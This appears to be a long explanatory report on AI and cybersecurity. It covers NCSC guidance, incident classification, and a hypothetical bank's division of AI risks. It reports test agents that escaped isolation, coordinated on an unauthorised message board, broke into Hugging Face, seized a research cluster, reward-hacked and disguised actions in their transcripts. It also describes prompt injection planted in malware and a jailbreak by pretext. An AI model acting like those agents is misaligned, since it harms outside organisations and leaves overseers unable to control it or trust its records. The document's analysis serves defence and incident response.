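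Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC had observed such a rise. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) offered advice on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them.

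O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some had breached systems or made services unavailable. The attackers used common tools designed for testing defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

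*Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) points out that fast automated attacks are much older than AI agents. The 2017 ransomware WannaCry spread between computers and networks with no human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because someone activated its kill switch. MalwareTech is right that speed alone does not require an AI defence, but WannaCry repeated one fixed technique, while an agent can try a different weakness when the first attempt fails.

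The NCSC's annual figures also support the use of ordinary controls. It received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The lender can block many of these routes by patching promptly and using a login method that does not rely on passwords alone, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

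### Why defenders automate more cautiously

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can automate their work more freely than defenders. The piece opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

An attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or fails. If it fails, the agent can usually try again, and the attacker loses little. Martin reports Chismon's view that a defender often has no such signal. If the lender changes a firewall rule and then sees no attack, the rule may have worked or nobody may have attacked.

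The defender also acts on systems the business is using, so a bad patch could take down the lender's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely, and do the same harm as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each such action and be accountable for it.

The NCSC offers five criteria for judging how risky an automated action is: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The lender could use them to compare two responses to an intrusion.

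| Criterion | Disconnect one branch clerk's laptop | Install an urgent patch on the VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Everyone who works remotely |
| Impact | The clerk loses an hour's work | A faulty patch could lock out all remote staff |
| Criticality | The branch has other laptops | Staff who approve payments depend on it |
| Predictability | The result is nearly always the same | The result depends on settings and old equipment |
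| Reversibility | Staff can reconnect it in minutes | An engineer may have to visit the data centre |

Given these answers, the lender could let software disconnect the laptop immediately but have a person approve the patch. The answers would change if the laptop belonged to the only person who could release salary payments that day.

In the lowest-risk tasks, AI usually advises a person and does not act on a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. One example is summarising reports about new threats. A wrong summary can still mislead the analyst, but it cannot disconnect any users.

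Chismon wants research on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk. One question is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. A lender that checked only last month's logs before blocking an apparently unused route might cut off a partner that connects once a year to send tax records.

### Reasons for more optimism

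In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that Chismon overstates the attackers' freedom, because they also have to keep their agents hidden and on target. An agent that contacts the wrong victim or leaves evidence could get its operator arrested, whereas a defender who breaks the VPN may face an outage review or a lawsuit. The threat of arrest probably does little to deter hackers who work for a state or live where the police will not pursue them.

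Krell also recommends that organisations approve types of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and have a tested way to undo each one. This is close to the NCSC's advice, so the two sides disagree more about how constrained attackers are than about what the lender should do.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for defenders. They design the network, can watch what happens on it, and outnumber attackers. An attack also takes time and must get past every layer of defence. AI could strengthen some of these advantages, for example by monitoring parts of the lender's network that nobody has had time to check.

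A team can use most of these advantages without changing a live system. ITPro reports that, according to the NCSC, defenders generally use offensive techniques in ways that limit the risk to the business. They test an application before release and report any flaws to its developers. An agent that crashes a test copy of the lender's website has found a flaw without harming any customers. Chismon's argument therefore applies most strongly to automated responses and much less to searches for flaws.

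The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC have also made a more hopeful case together. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says defenders can use AI to harden systems, improve detection and investigation, and automate responses. It adds that organisations can build foundations now to help defenders keep an advantage as AI improves. This is compatible with Chismon's warning, because he also expects safe automation to take time and research.

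Nobody has measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI's potential effects on the balance between them as significant and difficult to measure. Counts of attacks and patches cannot settle the question, because a rise in patches may mean either that software has become safer or that researchers are finding old flaws faster. In December the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

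### The Cyber Shield plan

The British government wants to build the kind of automated defence that Chismon says is not ready. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed in May 2026 that it planned to have a national Cyber Shield within five years. The shield would use AI agents to identify threats to critical services such as energy, water, healthcare and finance.

The NCSC's reason is that attacks have become faster. It said in July that AI had cut some attack activities from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. If an attacker needs ten minutes and the lender's on-call analyst takes half an hour to respond, an analyst who must approve every action will often be too late.

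Under the plan, "red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents would contain attacks and make repairs. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the NCSC thinks the agents must be able to explain their actions, work under the control of individual organisations or at national level, share what they learn, and take rapid measures such as blocking malicious web domains across the country. The NCSC would start with government and critical sectors and later move to commercial systems. According to techUK, the NCSC will provide the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools.

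Practitioners broadly welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations could use it soon. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the flaws a large scanner found. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, said testers often find weak passwords and bad settings, which attackers can exploit without sophisticated methods. The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges" and says government cannot build the shield alone. Chismon tells organisations not to wait for it.

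### When the defender's AI is the target

Axelsson predicted in 2000 that wider use of intrusion detectors would bring more attacks on the detectors. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber showed how easily evasion could defeat an antivirus product from Cylance that used machine learning to recognise malicious files. The product gave too much weight to text from a popular video game. When the researchers attached that text to 384 malicious files, the product accepted nearly 90% of them, although the files could still do the same damage. A high detection rate on ordinary malware would not have revealed this weakness. Cylance later issued a fix.

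An attacker can also train an anomaly detector to accept an intrusion. An intruder with a payroll clerk's password might open five extra files on the first night, ten on the second and twenty on the third. If the detector keeps updating its baseline of normal behaviour, it may classify the final theft as routine. Axelsson listed this weakness. Defenders can reduce it by comparing each week's behaviour with a fixed earlier period as well as with the previous week.

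Security assistants built on language models are also exposed to prompt injection, because attackers write much of the text these assistants read. In 2025 the security company Check Point described malware containing instructions for any AI analysing it to report the file as harmless. The models Check Point tested did not follow the instructions, and the malware seemed to be an unfinished prototype. But given Nasr and colleagues' results against other defences, this one failed attempt is weak evidence of safety.

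An assistant that investigates phishing has to read hostile emails, so the lender cannot shield it from outsiders' emails, though it can do so for an assistant that drafts board reports.

A misled assistant that can only read and summarise might call an attack harmless. If it can also act, it might lock staff accounts or open a firewall. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against giving agents broad access, but a company might let a defensive agent read every log and control every machine.

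Attackers may not need to fool the model. If the lender's software locks any account after a burst of failed logins, an intruder can lock out the whole security team by repeatedly entering wrong passwords for their accounts. Shared defences could spread a similar mistake. If Cyber Shield's agents accepted a false report that a payment company's domain was malicious, organisations across the country might block it.

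The lender can stop a manipulated assistant from hiding an attack by letting it raise an alert's priority but never close one, though this would bring back all 1,019 alerts. A compromise is to let it close an alert only when the evidence comes from fields that outsiders cannot edit, such as a laptop's registered owner, and to send any alert that depends on an email or file to an analyst. Ordinary signature checks should keep running alongside the assistant so that an attacker has to defeat both.

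The team should also stage a harmless mock attack each day, without telling the detector's operators when. If no alert arrives, something is wrong with the detector, the logs or the connection between them. Staff should vary the test, because an altered detector might still recognise last week's version but miss a real intruder.

The lender can limit automated responses using ordinary software that the model cannot change. For example, it could let the agent lock at most five accounts an hour, and none belonging to the people who can switch the agent off. The agent could still stop the intruder who had the payroll clerk's password, but an attacker who took control of the agent could not lock out the whole company before someone noticed.

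## Incidents that do not fit one category

Suppose a customer tells the lender's chat assistant that he is writing a novel, and asks for a letter that would persuade a pensioner to give up her bank details. The assistant writes the letter despite instructions to refuse such requests, and the customer posts it to 40 pensioners. The customer is an adversary, but nobody has stolen or altered anything and the service is still running, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact.

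A security team would ask whether anyone had compromised the assistant, and might close the case if it found nothing wrong with the weights or accounts. A responsible AI team would ask whether the assistant should write free-form letters at all, and who is accountable to the pensioners. The model's developer would check whether the customer broke its terms of use, then perhaps close the customer's account and adjust its filters.

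### Where to file misuse

In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which the AI is the object, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers those in which the AI is the subject, including help with a crime, false answers and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). The fraudulent letter therefore falls into the same category as unintended errors.

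This division is awkward in places. Stealing a model counts as an attack on it, but distilling it to train an uncensored version counts as misuse, although both take something from the owner.

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the same workshop, McGregor (2026) sorted incidents into three groups: security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, where people intend harm; and accidents. McGregor runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. He added that misuse is also a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. He classed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter, as a security incident.

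By that rule, the lender has had a security incident. If the customer had got the same letter from an unrestricted model on his own laptop, it would be misuse only, even though the harm to the pensioners would be the same. The rule is useful for assigning repairs, because the lender has a restriction to fix, while nobody is in a position to restrict the model on the laptop. But it also makes the number of security incidents depend on what the owner chose to forbid, so a lender that never told its assistant to refuse fraud would record fewer of them.

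The lender could avoid the argument by recording two events. The customer first bypassed a restriction, which is an attack on the assistant and a matter for AI security. He then used the letter against other people, which is an AI-enabled attack. Either event can happen without the other. A tester might bypass the restriction without harming anyone. A fraudster might ask for a polite reminder to confirm account details, which the assistant can write without any restriction being bypassed.

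In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner says that many security teams lack a shared definition of an AI incident. He also predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies or misguided AI behaviour, not from malicious attacks. A serious incident of this kind has already happened.

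### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters in its customers' versions. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

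The agents got around both limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised. These agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

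No person told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues describe some tasks as impossible. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scoring program. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

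The accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show who noticed what:

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage, and later rebuild the affected service | |
| 8 July | Tests have resumed, and agents regain internet access | |
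| 11–13 July | Agents carry on the attack unnoticed | Agents enter and spread through internal systems over a weekend |
| By 16 July | | Staff have stopped the intrusion, and disclose it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20–21 July | Staff connect the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI discloses its role | |

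Hugging Face, the victim, caught the agents days before OpenAI, their operator, did. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added that some of its agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. Others had used accounts on four other online services, and by 19 July agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

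The counts come from a fairly independent source. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. However, OpenAI could redact their report, and they had only six days on its premises. They also used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents being studied had disguised some of their own actions, so the transcripts themselves were not fully trustworthy.

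### Two companies, two kinds of failure

Hugging Face staff handled an ordinary intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and telling the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, called the breach one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent. A day later it emerged that no criminal had launched the agent, contrary to what a reader would naturally have assumed, but Hugging Face did not need to undo anything it had done to stop the intrusion.

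AI-driven cyber defence worked well for detecting and investigating this intrusion but did not prevent it. Language models sorted Hugging Face's alerts and connected the ones that revealed the break-in. Other models then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

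Controls against misuse hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. The company first sent its attack logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model on its own computers, and now advises others to have one ready. The fraudster's novel and Hugging Face's logs are opposite cases of the same problem, which is that a filter can check the text of a request but has little evidence of its purpose.

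The OpenAI incident involved no intruder. A conventional threat model for this test would have listed people trying to steal an unreleased model, but not the model itself as a threat. Even so, the controls that should have contained the agents, isolation and limited access, are security controls that security engineers build. The engineers had tested the isolation, but the agents found unknown flaws in it.

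Monitoring should have caught the breach that isolation failed to prevent. OpenAI already used AI to read the written reasoning of many of its agents for signs of trouble, but did not run those monitors on this test. It now says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' inquiry. Although OpenAI could not have kept every safeguard it applies to customers, because refusals would have spoiled a measurement of hacking ability, a monitor that only raised alerts need not have lowered any score.

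The most avoidable failure was organisational. One team saw the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this its main finding, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. A responsible AI programme is supposed to establish who can stop a system and who must be told about a problem, and to assess possible harm to outsiders. But most such programmes start with systems a firm is about to use, and this model was never meant for release. If a programme had covered internal tests, its staff could have asked what agents with fewer restrictions would do when given impossible tasks and no reason to give up.

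OpenAI has since changed its security and the models' training. It restricted access to the research model that had driven most of the attack, paused some training, and isolated risky tests more strictly from the internet and other systems. It requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New training tasks reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

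Martin reported that, like OpenAI's models, those from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases using basic methods.

### How US agencies responded

NIST's workshop took place two months before the intrusion, and the workshop report, IR 8621, appeared in November. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61, its core guide to handling security incidents, last revised in April 2025. Under the plan, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines.

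The July incident would be hard to classify under that division. For Hugging Face, the existing guide to intrusions covers most of what happened. For OpenAI, the reward hacking suggests Part B, since Raunak and Cihon list it as a malfunction. But their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers any occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system "without lawful authority". The definition does not mention an outside attacker, and OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster they had no authority to enter, so the case could also count as a cybersecurity incident. If separate teams owned the two parts, each could reasonably leave the case to the other.

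On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. According to National Law Review, a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

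The practices follow five stages, and several of them match what went wrong in July:

| Stage | Some of what the agencies recommend | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses; start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk | The isolation had flaws that nobody knew about |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the machines and the network; keep agents away from the logs | The monitors of reasoning did not cover the test |
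| Respond | Shut down affected agents and pause similar ones; preserve the weights and logs | Staff began stopping test runs on 19 July |
| Recover | Show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident before restarting | Agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service |
| Report | Tell everyone affected, including those who were not the final target; inform government and the public | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first |

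Recovery carries a risk specific to machine learning, because a model trained against the visible signs of an incident may learn to hide them. The agencies therefore ask that recovery not make later problems harder to detect. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

CISA says the voluntary incident guidance it issued with NIST and the NSA is particularly for agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that are not yet public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance is much less useful to victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between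 July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the known victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

The article's best point is that victims may learn of a breach after their logs are gone. It says OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days. A victim that kept its logs for a typical 90 days would have had six days left before the evidence began to disappear. Google took roughly four months to confirm that one of its models had breached three companies, by which time such logs would be gone. The author's company sells security, but his advice that victims keep logs longer and report the event as an intrusion costs little to follow.

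### The agent as adversary, or a fourth category

One way to handle cases like July's is to widen the definition of "adversary" to include the AI system itself. Most controls work whatever the attacker's motive. The lender already limits what a contractor with a valid password can reach, and can limit its own agent the same way. The US practices include much of this approach, since they call for operators to attack their own monitors and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. NSA guidance on agents also lists misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour among security risks. The disguised transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found are good evidence for this approach, because an operator who assumed agents would leave honest records would have had no reason to check the transcripts.

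Calling the agents an "adversary" can mislead, though, about the cause of the incident. OpenAI responded to the July outage much as it would have to an outsider, by blocking a known route and removing exposed credentials, but agents were back on the internet within days. Stronger access controls would not have changed what the next model learned, because OpenAI was producing the agents itself and had unintentionally rewarded, during training, some of the complex cheating that came before the attack.

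The "security incident" label also suits companies. McGregor observed that companies collaborate on security problems, whereas a catalogue of their products' accidents raises the question of liability. To its credit, OpenAI later broadened its account. Its July statement called the event a security incident, but by August it had concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

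The alternative is a fourth category for agents that exceed their instructions. Older schemes place these cases in broader categories. For example, a scheme presented by In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, puts unauthorised decisions under "unintentional", next to user error. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a separate record that includes near-misses. It cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. Investigators found no resulting harm, so a list of breaches would omit all ten. A duty to record near-misses would have given the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May somewhere to send its report.

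A category based on cause is little help at the start of an incident, when the cause is usually unknown. Hugging Face contained its intrusion before it learned who was behind it. Excluding actions that an adversary directed also conflicts with counting agents as adversaries, if an organisation does both in the same definition. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its plan was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. If agents count as adversaries, that message was an adversary's instruction, and the category excludes what the first agent did in response.

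The lender should design its controls on the assumption that its own agent may act like an attacker. But when it classifies an incident, it should use "adversary" only for people and systems outside its control, and record separately whether anyone directed the agent.

Suppose a lender's email agent changes 300 repayment dates without any customer requesting it. In the first hour, staff revoke the agent's access, save the logs and restore the dates, whatever the cause. If they find a hostile email, the AI security team has to fix the vulnerability it exploited. If they find none, the agent's owner has to work out why the agent made the changes, and keep it switched off until tests show that new limits would have prevented them. In both cases, customers who paid a late fee because of a wrong date should get their money back.

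## Dividing risks and controls in a bank

Suppose the lender is a bank with €120 billion in assets, a head office in the euro area and an American subsidiary with $40 billion. It scores 200,000 loan applications a year with a model it built itself. Its customer-service agent runs on a language model that a supplier hosts. The agent can look up accounts, move repayment dates and refund fees of up to $50. The bank has also bought a threat detector, which learns how each employee normally works and locks accounts when their activity departs from that pattern.

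The bank divides the work among three teams. The responsible AI team reports to the chief risk officer, while the AI security team and the security operations team report to the head of security. The table lists ten of the bank's risks and the team responsible for each.

| Cause | Harm | Responsible team | Main control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records understate how many self-employed borrowers repay | Good applicants lose loans | Responsible AI | Compare error rates between groups before release and every month | Results with margins of error and the hash of the tested model |
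| The detector treats night work as suspicious | Staff on late shifts lose access to their accounts | Responsible AI | Compare false alarms by shift, and give locked-out staff a person to call | False-alarm rate for each shift, and minutes until access returns |
| The agent misstates a due date, with no attacker involved | Customers pay late fees | Responsible AI | Have ordinary software supply every date and sum | A weekly sample of conversations checked against account records |
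| A contractor adds false repayment records | Fraudsters get loans | AI security | Match training records to the payment ledger | Share of deliberately planted false records that the check finds |
| An intruder replaces the approved scoring model | Any applicant may get a wrong decision | AI security | Check the file's signature and version at every start | A drill in which the servers refuse an altered file and an outdated one |
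| A fraud ring copies the scoring model by querying it | The ring can rehearse applications in private | AI security | Verify identities, limit applications and hide exact scores | How closely a red team's copy matches the model under those limits |
| A letter that a customer uploads contains hidden instructions for the agent | False refunds or leaked account details | AI security | Limit the agent to that customer's account | A red team's record of what the agent could reach once an attack had worked |
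| A thief uses a clerk's stolen password | Customer files leave the bank | Security operations | Require a physical login key, with the detector as a second line | Share of mock intrusions detected, and minutes until someone responds |
| An intruder changes a clerk's habits slowly until the detector accepts them | The theft goes unnoticed | Security operations, with help from AI security | Compare behaviour with a fixed earlier period | The result of a mock theft that grows over several weeks |
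| The supplier changes the language model behind the agent | Earlier test results no longer apply | Nobody, until the bank names an owner | Require notice, then repeat the tests | A staged change that the bank's daily tests detect |

The last column contains no policies or certificates, which banks already have plenty of. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes the CRI Profile, a list of diagnostic statements that nearly 50 financial institutions use to show that they meet more than 2,500 regulatory expectations. One statement is that the board or one of its committees has approved the bank's strategies for managing technology and cybersecurity risk. A bank that can truthfully confirm this avoids a lot of duplicate paperwork, but its board cannot learn from the answer whether the servers would reject an altered model.

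### The change that every team leaves to another

The bank approved its agent in March after testing it for wrong answers and prompt injection. In June the supplier replaces the agent's language model with a newer one, but the web address, the contract and the agent's name stay the same.

The responsible AI team assumes that AI security would notice a change to the model, because AI security checks model hashes. But the bank never receives this model's weights, so there is no file to hash. AI security assumes that the responsible AI team approves every new version, as it does for the scoring model, but that team doesn't approve new versions of this one. Security operations sees encrypted traffic to an approved supplier, as it did in May.

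PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that suppliers can switch models, add AI features or introduce agents under contracts written before those capabilities existed. Polsinelli recommends terms that require suppliers to give notice of material changes. The advice is sound, though the firm has a commercial interest in it because it drafts contracts.

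A contract term requiring notice of model changes works only if the supplier remembers to give it. The bank can also send the agent the same 500 questions every night and compare the answers with known facts. If the agent usually gets 10 wrong and one night gets 30 wrong, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second set of questions should contain known injection attempts. These tests would not find a hidden backdoor or reveal a new model that did equally well on them, so the bank needs both the tests and the contract term.

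It also needs one person to receive the notice and the test results. The manager who runs customer service is a good choice, provided she can switch the agent off without permission from the three teams.

### Who owns AI security in practice

Surveys suggest security staff often have little say over AI. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 cybersecurity professionals for its *State of Cybersecurity 2024*, which Adobe sponsored. Only 35% said they or their team helped write their employer's policy on AI use, and 45% had no part in developing, introducing or implementing AI systems. In the 2025 edition, which had more than 3,800 respondents and the same sponsor, the share who helped with AI governance rose to 47%.

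Responsibility for AI governance is also spread across senior leaders. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, published a survey of 1,491 people in March 2025. Among those whose employers used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% named the board. On average, respondents said two leaders shared the job.

All these figures concern AI policy and governance in general. A company might have a chief executive who oversees AI governance and still have nobody who would investigate a poisoned dataset. Whether staff have practised responding to an AI incident is more telling. *This will be a major revamp of almost everything we do* (ITPro, 2026) reports that 71% of European security professionals in ISACA's 2026 research said they had never conducted such an exercise, but it gives no sample size. ISACA sells training in AI security and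 audit, so it benefits from bad news about preparedness. Respondents may also not know about exercises that other departments ran, though leaving the security team out of an AI incident exercise would itself be a weakness.

The hypothetical bank could learn more from an afternoon's exercise than from any of these surveys. In the exercise, someone announces that the agent has refunded fees to 90 strangers, and an observer records who takes charge and how long it takes to switch the agent off.

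### Taking away one programme at a time

Now suppose that the bank closes one programme while the other two work perfectly.

Without the **responsible AI programme**, the scoring model goes on refusing good self-employed borrowers, and the detector goes on locking out night-shift staff. Suppose 20,000 self-employed people who would repay apply each year, and the model wrongly refuses 15% of them, compared with 5% of equally reliable salaried people. The extra 10 percentage points amount to 2,000 people a year. The signature check passes because nobody has altered the model, and the detector raises no alert because nobody has broken in. The bank also loses the interest on 2,000 sound loans, but this loss doesn't appear in its accounts because people who never got a loan leave no record of repaying it.

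Without **AI security**, a fraud ring copies the scoring model and uses the copy to find loan applications that will pass. It submits 300 of them under stolen identities, each for $15,000, and repays nothing, which costs the bank $4.5 million. The responsible AI team's monthly comparison hardly changes, because 300 is only 0.15% of the year's applications. The detector misses the ring because it monitors employees' accounts, and the ring applies through the public website like any other customer.

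Without **AI-driven cyber defence**, the bank's scoring model remains fair and its agent remains protected against injection. The bank also keeps its ordinary security, including firewalls and people who read alerts, but it mainly loses time in responding to attacks. For example, if a thief with a clerk's password copies 50 customer files a minute, a detector that locks the account after five minutes limits the theft to 250 files. If an analyst notices only after seven hours, the thief has 21,000.

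The three programmes are less independent if the bank's ordinary security fails too. An attacker who gains access to administrators' accounts might steal the key that signs approved models, and the signature check would then accept whatever the attacker installed.

A bank can often remedy the first harm from a security failure by refunding money, but with a medical device the first harm may be physical. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott had flaws that could let someone nearby drain the battery or change the pacing. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack. The fix was a software update at a clinic, but the manufacturer's experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003% chance that a device would stop working completely, or about 14 failed pacemakers if every patient had the update. This problem does not depend on AI,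 but an AI system that sets insulin doses would pose it too. A hospital cannot leave such a decision to its security team, because doctors have to weigh the danger of an attack against the danger of the fix.

### Reasons for refusal

The two teams' aims can conflict even when each team does its job. When they do, both teams should measure what each option would cost, then the chief risk officer should decide in writing and set a date for reviewing the decision.

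The first conflict is over explanations. American law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the reasons can also help someone copy the model.

Take the simple scoring model from the earlier sections, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

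score = 0.5 × income − 1.0 × debt − 0.5

An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1.6 scores −0.1. The bank helpfully writes that an income of 4.2 would have been enough. A second applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 1.2, learns that 3.4 would have been enough. Both answers lie exactly on the decision boundary, so a competitor who has both letters can draw the line through them:

slope = (1.6 − 1.2) ÷ (4.2 − 3.4) = 0.5

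largest debt the model accepts = 0.5 × income − 0.5

The competitor has learned the bank's rule for granting loans from two refusals and the explanations that came with them. Without the explanations, it would have learned only that those two applications did not meet the rule.

Milli and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in 2019 in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, which studied explanations of how much each input affects the score. One such explanation reveals every weight of a linear model. For a simple neural network, such explanations let an attacker reconstruct the model with far fewer queries than it would otherwise take. In 2020, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used "you would have been approved if" explanations to copy models accurately with few queries. Dissanayake and Dutta improved this kind of attack in 2024 by using the fact that such explanations lie close to the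 boundary between approval and refusal. The attackers in these studies could query the model many times and got precise answers, whereas a refused applicant ordinarily gets one letter.

Gaming is a separate risk from copying. If the bank tells an applicant that her debt is too high and she pays some of it off, she has become a better borrower, as the explanation intended. The bank should worry only about changes that raise the score without lowering the risk, such as an invented job title. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated digital lending and let people profit by changing how they used their phones. Decision rules that allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour did better than standard ones, even when the rules were public.

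The bank should therefore give the true main reasons in words, without weights or exact distances to the boundary. It should verify income and debt from documents and limit how often each person can apply. A human reviewer can see the full calculation when an applicant appeals. Security staff may choose the form of an explanation but should not be able to withhold it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm actually used their data. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

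### Sensitive data for fairness tests

The responsible AI team has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity to compare approval rates across ethnic groups. The AI security team would prefer that the bank not hold this data, because attackers could steal it.

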